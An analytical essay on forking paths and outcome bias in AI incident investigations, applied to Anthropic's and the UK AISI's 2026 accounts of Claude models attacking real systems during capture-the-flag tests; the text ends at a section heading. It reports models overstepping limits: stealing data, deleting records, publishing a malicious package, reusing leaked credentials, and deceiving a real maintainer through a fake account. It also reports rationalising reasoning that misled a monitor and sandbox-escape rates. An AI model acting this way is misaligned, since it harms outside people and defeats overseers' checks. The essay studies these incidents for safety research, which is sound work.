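# Forking paths and post hoc analysis in AI safety incident investigations

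## Why a measure chosen after the outcome proves less

When an AI system does something harmful or alarming, its developer, a government institute or an outside research group may investigate. Their main evidence is the transcript, a log of the system's actions, the replies it received and the reasoning it wrote along the way. This written reasoning, called the chain of thought, may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Investigators already know how the episode ended when they decide which other transcripts to read, what to count as a sign of bad intent and how to grade it. Statisticians use the term "forking paths" for the problem that arises when such decisions depend on what the data showed. A dataset allows many defensible analyses, and the analyst chooses the one that looks best given the data, often without noticing that there were others.

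Take an invented case. A company asks an AI agent to speed up a nightly data job. By morning the job runs faster and an audit log has gone. An investigator opens the transcript to find out whether the agent meant to hide something. She could reasonably treat any of five things as a measure of bad intent:

1. The chain of thought mentions monitoring, or who might be watching.
2. The agent's closing report leaves out the deletion.
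3. The agent tried to get round a permission it lacked.
4. The agent deletes the log again in most resampled runs. (Resampling means restarting the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing it, to see what it does next.)
5. An LLM grader, which is a language model that classifies or scores another model's output, rates the run as deceptive.

The investigator finds that the agent's chain of thought is all about disk space and that the agent never tried to exceed its permissions, but its closing report does not mention that it deleted the log. She writes that an agent that keeps a deletion from its user shows an intent to deceive, and she reports only the omission. Every sentence in her write-up is true, a sensible colleague would accept the measure, and she ran only one analysis. But if the closing report had mentioned the deletion and the chain of thought had included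 a line about nobody ever checking that log, she would have written about that line instead.

### One analysis is enough

In *The garden of forking paths*, the statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) describe four things an analyst might be doing. Here *y* is the data, φ is the set of choices about what to exclude, how to code the data and which comparison to make, and *T* is the resulting test.

- Only one test is possible, so the analyst computes *T(y)*.
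- Several tests are possible, but the analyst fixed φ beforehand and computes *T(y; φ)*.
- The analyst computes a single test, but different data would have led to a different one. The choices are themselves a function of the data: *T(y; φ(y))*.
- The analyst computes many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think that most researchers whose work they criticise are computing *T(y; φ(y))*, a single test chosen in light of the data. These researchers hear an accusation that they ran many tests and hid the failures, truthfully deny it, and wrongly conclude that the criticism does not apply to them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, so computing it requires knowing what the analyst would have done with datasets that were never observed. In 2016 the American Statistical Association declared that readers need to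 know how many analyses a researcher conducted, and which. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but thought this insufficient. Even a complete list of the analyses someone ran leaves out the ones they would have run on other data.

Two psychology papers from 2013 show how natural these choices feel. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues, in the same journal, studied fertility and voting by comparing days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and discarding the rest. They reported a difference between single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy had reported an overall effect. Each set of rules has a rationale. If red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have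 dropped those days and cited the literature for doing so. They replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, such as hypotheses about red alone, pink alone, both colors together, only students, or only older women. In his public reply to Beall and Tracy, Gelman (2014) insisted that running only one analysis of the data does not protect against this problem.

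Several related terms describe things the invented investigator did not do. She would have been p-hacking if she had tried all five measures and reported only the one that showed an effect. (Gelman and Loken also call this fishing, and regret having used the word about people who had not done it.) She would have been cherry-picking if she had held forty transcripts of the same job and presented the worst as typical. HARKing, which Vaccaro (2026) expands in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* as "hypothesizing after results are known", concerns how the work is presented. She would have been HARKing if her write-up had opened with the question of whether agents hide deletions from their users, as if she had brought that question to the transcript instead of finding it there. Multiple comparisons is the general statistical problem that more tests create more chances of a false alarm.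 Making many comparisons is not improper, and an analyst who knows how many she made can correct for them. With forking paths she has no such number, because the other tests are only ones she would have run if the data had been different.

That last distinction is hard to draw, and Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, questioned Gelman about it in an exchange published as *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018). One example in the 2013 paper is a hypothetical study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths test framed around either health care or the military. The effect might appear only among men, only among women, or as a difference between the two. Wiebe thought this was just multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. But the researcher in the example need not run them all. He looks at the data, sees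 where the pattern lies, finds a theory that fits it (men are more ideological, say, or women more sensitive to context) and tests that.

A researcher may also concede that other data would have led to another paper but see no problem with that, since a paper ought to report what its authors found. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this view. But the p-value is then no longer valid, so nobody can say that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

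They also say that flexible analysis does little damage where effects are large and measurement is good. If the agent had written that it was deleting the log so that the auditors would not see it, and had then done so, the choice among five measures would hardly matter. The choice matters when the evidence is as weak as a missing line in a closing report.

### What the choice costs

Suppose an analyst runs *k* independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is going on. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

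1 − 0.95^*k*

which comes to 23% for five tests, about 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Real analytic choices overlap, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulation instead. It coined the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices left open to an analyst, such as which cases, measures, exclusions and tests to use. Each simulated scenario started with two groups of 20 random observations, with no real effect, and included one or more of four common liberties in handling the data. The simulation repeated each scenario 15,000 times.

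| Liberty taken | Chance of at least one "significant" result (p < .05) |
|---|---|
| A. Two outcome measures, correlated at 0.5; test each one and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or for neither | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
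| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The bottom figure is what about eighteen independent tests would give. None of the four liberties looks like misconduct, and Simmons and colleagues don't treat them as misconduct. They blame uncertainty about the right choice, combined with the researcher's wish for a result. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that some researchers discarded reaction times as "too fast" if they were below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, while others discarded the fastest 2.5%, and none of these rules is wrong.

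Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental that came free with Windows 7, and then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040), although a song cannot change a birth date. Later in the same paper, Simmons and colleagues disclose that the full study had 34 students, a third song and ten further questions, and that they checked for significance after every ten or so participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was .33.

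The 60.7% is the simulated false-positive rate when no real effect exists and the analyst is free to take all four liberties. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observes that many later articles quoted the 2011 paper to suggest that published psychology is full of false positives. The simulation cannot establish that, because it contains no information about how often researchers take all four liberties or how often the effects they look for are real.

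Incident reports seldom contain p-values, so likelihood ratios suit them better. The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a piece of evidence as the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds after taking the evidence into account.

In a made-up example, a measure of bad intent comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and with probability 0.2 if it is not. An investigator who chose that measure beforehand and then got a positive result should triple her odds of misalignment, because 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If she first thought misalignment was 20% likely, she should now think it is 43% likely.

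If an investigator has five such measures and reports whichever one gives a positive result, her readers learn only that at least one of the five did.

- If the model is misaligned, the probability is 1 − 0.4^5 = 0.990.
- If it is not, the probability is 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672.

The ratio has dropped to about 1.47, and the same 20% rises only to 27%. With ten measures to choose from, the two probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.893, the ratio is about 1.12, and the reader ends at 22%, barely above where she began. The evidence is weaker because a report of this kind was nearly bound to appear whether or not the hypothesis was true, even though the measure it uses is as selective as before.

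These calculations hold only if the measures are independent given whether the model is misaligned. Measures from a single transcript rarely are, because an agent that considers who is watching is also more likely to omit things from its report. If the five measures were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one measure and the ratio would stay at 3. With partial overlap, the ratio will usually fall between 1.47 and 3. Simmons and colleagues make the same point about their two outcome variables, where a lower correlation produces more false alarms.

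The hypothetical investigator also ignored the evidence from the measures that did not fire. Using the same numbers, a measure that fires multiplies the odds of misalignment by 3, and one that does not fire multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. Of the three measures she checked, the omission fired, but the chain of thought and the permissions did not. Together they give 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, which is slight evidence that the model is *not* misaligned. A reader who knows only about the omission, and assumes that she had planned to look for it, will put the ratio at 3. If she had also used the resampled runs and the LLM grader, and neither had fired, the combined ratio would have been about 0.19, or more than five to one against misalignment.

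### A transcript picked because it was striking

An incident investigation involves a further choice, because someone selects the transcript before anyone chooses a measure. A company may log enormous numbers of agent runs, and investigators see only the few that alarmed a monitor, a user or a victim. Suppose a harmless model, through clumsiness or unlucky phrasing, produces a transcript that reads like deliberate sabotage once in 20,000 runs. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one such transcript is above 99%. A misaligned model would produce one too, so with these numbers, finding an alarming transcript barely helps investigators tell the two models apart.

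The transcript proves that the model can behave this way, since one case is enough to show that. Establishing how often the model does so, or why, requires more evidence than the case that prompted the investigation.

The striking transcript is especially poor evidence for the explanation it suggested. The investigator got the idea that the agent might be concealing the deletion from a closing report that left it out. That omission was bound to fit her idea, because without it she would have had a different one. Since the fit was certain whether the idea was right or wrong, its likelihood ratio is 1.

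Bayesian statistics, which uses prior probabilities and likelihoods rather than p-values, could in principle avoid this problem if the analyst wrote down every hypothesis and its prior before opening the log. Gelman and Loken accept that a Bayesian approach is an option but add that the analysis must then use all the data, including the comparisons nobody highlighted. Simmons and colleagues are more skeptical, because choosing a prior case by case gives the analyst another degree of freedom.

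The usual remedy is to separate exploratory analysis, which generates a hypothesis, from confirmatory analysis, in which the analyst fixes a hypothesis first and then tests it on data that did not suggest it. Gelman and Loken describe how three psychologists, Nosek, Spies and Motyl, found a large and statistically significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Instead of publishing, they fixed a protocol and analysis in advance and ran the study again with a large new sample. If the first estimate was right, the second study had a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it found no statistically significant effect (p = .59).

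Political scientists cannot start new wars to test a theory, as Gelman and Loken remark, but AI investigators can get new data by resampling the model or reading transcripts that nobody has opened. However, as Vaccaro observes of experiments on AI agents, running another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so it is just as easy to keep trying configurations until one of them shows something.

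Selection also hides the cases needed for comparison. Baron and Hershey (1988) mention in passing, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, that a policy that turned out well does not usually get a commission of inquiry. In the invented case, nobody has read the closing reports from nights when nothing important went missing. If the agent routinely deletes temporary files and never lists them, its failure to mention the audit log is a reporting habit, but the investigator cannot find that out from the one transcript she has.

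### Judging with the ending known

The investigator also has to interpret what she measures. She must decide, for example, whether a line in the chain of thought counts as scheming or as ordinary caution, and she already knows the outcome when she decides. Psychologists distinguish two effects of knowing the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as having been more likely than it looked beforehand. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out, even when the judge has all the information the decision-maker had.

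*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the first experiments on hindsight bias, from 1975. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were each told that a different ending was the true one, so three of them received a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, people gave a higher probability to an ending they believed had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The estimate for a British victory was 34% in the group told no ending and 57% in the group told that the British had won.

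In the same experiment, Fischhoff also asked students to rate how relevant each fact in the passage was on a seven-point scale, which is closer to the problem of choosing measures. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won gave it 5.78, and students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. So the ending changed which facts they thought mattered, as well as the odds they gave. In a follow-up, Fischhoff told people the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it, but they overestimated what they would have known.

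FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one successful replication of this paper and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect. The failed ones are from 2024 and 2025.

Outcome bias has held up better in replication. Baron and Hershey described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician goes ahead with a bypass operation, knowing that 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and showed each of them only one ending.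 They found a larger gap, with the physician's decision rated 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The effect persisted among participants who said that outcomes should not be taken into account.

According to Baron and Hershey, an outcome is fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, because a bad result is then a reason to suspect that those things were bad. This partly applies to AI incidents. Nobody has full access to what drove the model, and the chain of thought may mislead, so the deleted log bears on the question of intent. The bias lies in counting it again each time an investigator reads an ambiguous line.

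The nearest parallel to an incident investigation comes from anaesthesia. From 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied closed claims against its members to find causes of injury and substandard care, and independent reviewers judged each file. Because the study relied on their judgments, the investigators examined how the reviewers might be biased, according to *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a meeting report from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

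Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, drawn from eight recognised classes of complication. Some patients had suffered temporary injuries and others permanent ones. For each case, they wrote a second version that was identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and assigned these to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know what the study was about. Each anaesthetist independently rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using a personal sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

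In 15 of the 21 pairs, the worse injury brought significantly harsher ratings. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. Hugh and Dekker point out in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that the reviewers were also more willing to pass judgement at all after a severe injury. The care in each pair was the same, so when the ratings differed, one set or the other was wrong, even though the reviewers were specialists assessing their own field. Six pairs showed no significant effect, and the reviewers had no written criteria, which probably let the outcome influence their ratings more than a strict checklist would have.

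Recent studies show the same effect, though the shifts are somewhat smaller. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, a June 2023 experiment, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic reasoning from 1 to 10, where 5 or below means insufficient. Only the last sentence of each case varied. Reasoning that led to a good outcome averaged 6.26, and identical reasoning that led to a bad one averaged 5.25, just above a fail. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three hospital incidents with investigation findings, and varied whether the patient came to little harm, severe harm or death. Ratings of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 out of 5 for the mildest outcome to 3.25 for the worst. The perceived importance of investigating rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73, so the outcome affects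 which cases get an inquiry as well as what the inquiry concludes. People with expertise in patient safety showed the same tendencies, but less strongly.

Using an LLM grader does not remove the problem, because a grader that receives the whole transcript also learns that the log was deleted. Vaccaro cites evidence that such graders have systematic biases, are affected by the order in which material appears, and change their verdicts from one version to the next. Somebody also has to write the grader's instructions, and if she writes them after reading the transcript, she already knows her own answer to a question such as "does the agent conceal its actions from the user?" Hugh and Dekker think that most remedies for outcome bias in negligence cases are weak, partly because it is so hard to keep the result from an expert witness. The outcome is easier to hide in a transcript than in a medical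 file, because an investigator can cut the transcript off before the deletion and give the earlier part to a reader who does not know what came next.

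## Anthropic's first and second accounts of its 2026 incidents

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explained the same three incidents twice, six weeks apart. In July it mainly blamed a faulty test set-up. In September, after more work on the same transcripts, it blamed the models' behaviour as well. (Neither account covers a separate incident in a UK government test.)

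All three incidents began in capture-the-flag exercises, which ask a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after its target went offline, and stopped when it recognised the company as real.

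### The July explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and for most of each run, they treated what they found as part of the exercise in their chains of thought. Anthropic took this reasoning to reflect what they believed. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, also attributes most of the trouble to open internet access and the models' belief that they were in a simulation.

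The July text already contained evidence for a harsher reading. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". The model then "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation, partly because the system calendar read 2026, and never reconsidered. Anthropic added that, whatever the model believed, going to such lengths was less than ideal behaviour.

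*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on investigating alarming behaviour, classifies a bad action by what the model believed. The action is misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake if the model caused harm without realising. In July Anthropic judged what the models knew by what they wrote, and concluded that their actions were close to mistakes in this sense. That reading was plausible, since the post lists ten cases where alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation.

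Anthropic also noticed in July that only the newest of the three models had stopped. It warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, and counted it as a reason for cautious optimism. In September it restarted that model, an internal research model, from the point where it had stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. The July pattern rested on a single stop, which the model usually did not repeat within ten actions. It might still have stopped later. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance over a hundred actions would be about 43%.

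### The September explanation

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on September 9, 2026. The assessment identifies two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It had begun its review on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day.

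For the new assessment, Anthropic read the chains of thought more closely, interrupted the transcripts to question the models, resampled from edited transcripts and used interpretability tools to examine the models' internal activations. It also tested one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the chain of thought and about 50% without it. The written reasoning had led it to treat the situation as if nothing real was at stake, much the same mistake Anthropic made in July.

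### Finding the incidents

In July Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In September it disclosed that it had relied on an AI agent for the search and had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying repeatedly to abandon its task. The July account had dated the earliest incidents to April.

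Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity". Anthropic had to choose which signs to scan for and where to set the threshold of severity. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the scan, because a method with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four looked like. Planting disguised incidents among the transcripts would have been a better test. These weaknesses affect the claim that there were no other such incidents, but not the claim that the models can behave this way.

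The numbers do not give a rate of misbehaviour either. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 runs include some in which the model never came across a real system to attack. Anthropic also selected one of the four Opus 4.7 runs, which it describes as largely similar, to analyse in depth because that run contained the most aggressive actions.

### Asking Mythos 5 what it believed

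Anthropic showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 each tool output (the reply a system returned to the model) without the surrounding transcript and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the run itself, the chain of thought clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%. It treated 72% as simulated and did not address the question for 27%.

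The 79% comes from answers to a direct question, whereas the 1% counts remarks the model volunteered while working on something else. Leaving out the cases where it made no remark only raises the 1% to 1.5%. A fairer alternative is to ask a direct question during the run, and Anthropic did something close to that by pausing the transcript at many points and asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went up, around action 1,400. A like-for-like comparison therefore shows little or no gap at first and a very large one later. The finding that context changed how the model read its evidence doesn't depend on comparing the two mismatched measures, but the size of the gap does.

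It is less certain whether the change is *bias*. The fresh instances also lacked the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt realistic-looking outputs. They may also mistake a good simulation for a real system. If they did so for 60% of simulated outputs, a "real" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.79 / 0.60, or about 1.3. Anthropic could have measured this false-alarm rate on runs that never left the simulation, but it does not report one.

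The results also depend on which part of the run is analysed. For the internal research model, Anthropic compared the same two kinds of judgement only over the period when the model was debating whether the internet was real, and got 66% in isolation and 31% in the run. Anthropic acknowledges that this choice of period explains part of the difference from Mythos 5, which barely debated the question.

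The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, 13% of answers acknowledged it, compared with 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses its concerns when communicating with humans. But a promise of privacy also hints that there is something to confess, and Anthropic found that rephrasing questions changed the answers. It could have tested this by putting the private question to a model in an environment that really was simulated. If admissions doubled there too, the effect would be due to suggestibility rather than concealment. The claim about suppression depends on that missing comparison, though the broader claim that something besides the evidence influenced the answers would hold either way.

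In another comparison, 13% of answers just after dangerous actions contained admissions, against 17% after other actions. Anthropic calls this weakly suggestive of rationalisation. If the numbers had been reversed, an investigator could have written that the model knew when it was doing harm and continued anyway. Anthropic says the effect is small, and without a prediction made beforehand it adds almost no evidence.

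When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of harm, Anthropic also asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model retreated to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of belief. In its published example, though, the model lowers its estimate that the target is real from 5% to between 1% and 2% or less, calling the 5% a lazy hedge. Someone who reconsiders an estimate like that need not have lied either time. The direction of the retreat is more informative than the inconsistency. When Anthropic pressed Opus 4.7 about who had authorised its attack, that model conceded every time that nobody had. Mythos 5 moved away from the questioner's suggestion, so a tendency to agree does not explain its answers.

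The interpretability results weakly support the same conclusion. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the descriptions indicated that it was real. In a separate analysis of answers to follow-up questions, Anthropic counted an answer as showing a signal of rationalisation only if at least ten tokens carried the signal in at least three of five repeated descriptions. Under that rule, 4% of the answers qualified, but a different threshold would have changed the figure. Anthropic concedes that the tool can produce false descriptions and that a description such as "building a justification" may only summarise what the model was writing. It treats these results as inconclusive, and its main findings do not depend on them.

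### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

Resampling lets investigators test what a model does as well as what it writes. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 58, when the model was exploring the systems within reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Anthropic edited the preceding output to look more real or more fake, for instance by adding certificate details. At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real more often when the evidence looked real, with the share of runs rising from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the sealed test environment, stayed at about 45%. Anthropic concluded that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model.

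This conclusion depends on how one measures awareness. The 88% includes any remark that the target *may* be real, and by that measure the model saw the danger and carried on. Anthropic also ended resampled runs, from both starting points, by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. After real-looking evidence, only 17% of the answers acknowledged this, compared with 10% with no edit and 3% after fake-looking evidence, and the error bars for the 17% and the 10% overlap. By this measure, the model usually failed to acknowledge any real effect even after real-looking evidence, and a model that sincerely believed in the simulation would have carried on too. The choice of measure therefore affects the charge of recklessness more than the charge of biased reasoning, which is that the model explained away stronger evidence.

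As further support, Anthropic cites five passages where the model reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. It notes that none of the passages occurred while the model was considering a harmful action.

Anthropic then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Uploads by the original route fell to zero, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Those runs could count as a failure to give up, or as correct behaviour, since the assignment was to attack simulated targets. Either way, the model stopped in most runs. Anthropic finds it worrying that only unambiguous evidence stopped it. That it stopped at all is also the best evidence for the July explanation, because the added line should not have stopped a model that would attack real and simulated targets alike.

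The last experiment tested a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's continued activity overrides the instruction.

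The turns after the reminder appear to come from the original run, when the model had received no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows the model reading an instruction and ignoring it for three turns, and its next move may continue that pattern. Anthropic acknowledges this general weakness of resampling from the middle of a transcript. It could instead have inserted the reminder and let the model write every later turn. Given the 90% figure, most of those runs would probably have stopped at once and never reached a third turn. Reminders clearly help under either design, since even 40% is far above zero, but the evidence for momentum depends on the design Anthropic chose.

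### Graders and comparisons

LLM graders classified many of these outputs. Anthropic designed the graders and read flagged outputs, but could not check every classification by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should make similar errors in both conditions. For example, if a grader missed half of all admissions, the true rates would be 26% and 54% rather than 13% and 27%, and admissions would still have roughly doubled.

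That defence works only if the edit leaves the grader's errors unchanged. Adding realistic details to a transcript could influence the grader, just as the chain of thought influenced Anthropic's monitor. The defence also doesn't cover the comparison of 79% with 1%, because one figure comes from direct verdicts and the other from interpreting free-flowing prose.

Anthropic trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling. Yet among the graded results, it is most confident in comparisons such as the resampling experiments. A reader could defend either ranking, and the choice would affect whether they were more sure of biased reasoning or of recklessness.

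### Ranking the models

Anthropic summarised its findings in a colour-coded table, which it calls a subjective assessment of how worrying each transcript is. Mythos 5 gets two reds and an orange. Opus 4.7 gets a green for accepting that its target was real while stating that it was part of the exercise. It also gets yellows for showing too little concern about real-world effects and for not checking its authorisation. Yet in July Anthropic had called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in impact and the only one in which a model kept attacking after learning that its environment was probably real.

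The colours mostly reflect how honestly a model dealt with evidence about its surroundings, and Opus 4.7 does well by that standard. It would get a red if the table had a column for knowingly attacking a real company. The existing columns also differ between models, since the third entry covers interpretability evidence for two of them and authorisation for Opus 4.7. These choices affect the ranking but not Anthropic's descriptions of the individual transcripts.

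Anthropic also calls Mythos 5 an outlier on tests of the behaviours in question, but it stands out from every other model only in a simulated capture-the-flag scenario that Anthropic built after the incidents to reproduce them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of that scenario, and the next-worst model, Opus 4.8, did so in 39%. In a sandbox scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. On a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and did better than seven older models, which averaged between roughly 4.5 and 5.9.

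### Why the September account carries more weight

Despite these open choices, the September account is much better supported than the July account it replaced. In July Anthropic relied mainly on what the models wrote. In September it used isolated judgements, repeated questioning and resampling, which all suggested that Mythos 5's stated confidence did not simply follow the evidence. These methods have different weaknesses. A leading question can distort an answer, but it cannot explain why the same model reads the same output differently out of context. The methods are not fully independent, since they share a transcript, a team and a reliance on LLM graders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. Anthropic mentions no plan that fixed the measures in advance.

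Anthropic did, however, publish results that complicate its case, including the line that stopped the uploads and the lack of evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can recode the chain of thought themselves.

The conclusion went against the company's interest too. Anthropic withdrew an explanation that had favoured its models and said that its pre-release testing had failed to warn of misalignment this severe. It also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one without certain alignment training environments, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers removing those environments a mistake. This argument from interest gives less support to the parts of the account that reflect well on Anthropic, such as the finding that its newer models behave better. Anthropic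 is cautious about that finding because, in these tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

### METR's review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend.

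No findings had appeared by November 23, 2026, when METR's *Updates* listed no report on the incidents and its newest entries were from November 5. According to The Decoder, METR has estimated that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months, so the delay is not surprising.

METR did publish other work on Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic allowed METR to share its highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Similar redactions to the incident report would prevent outsiders from checking many of the choices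 behind it.

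## Two investigations of the same attack during a UK government test

Neither of Anthropic's accounts covers the incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI was running capture-the-flag exercises. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI later reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

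In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means. When that failed, it picked open-source software with no established link to the exercise and submitted malicious code to the maintainer, a real person. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. The model replied from a fake account to make the code look safe, called the problem an honest mistake and tried to put the code back. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

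Some of AISI's exercises contained an error that put the intended solution off limits. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's concession that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI wrote in August that it was not yet certain what the model had understood and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". AISI and Anthropic each published a full analysis on October 23.

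### Replaying the attack from edited notes

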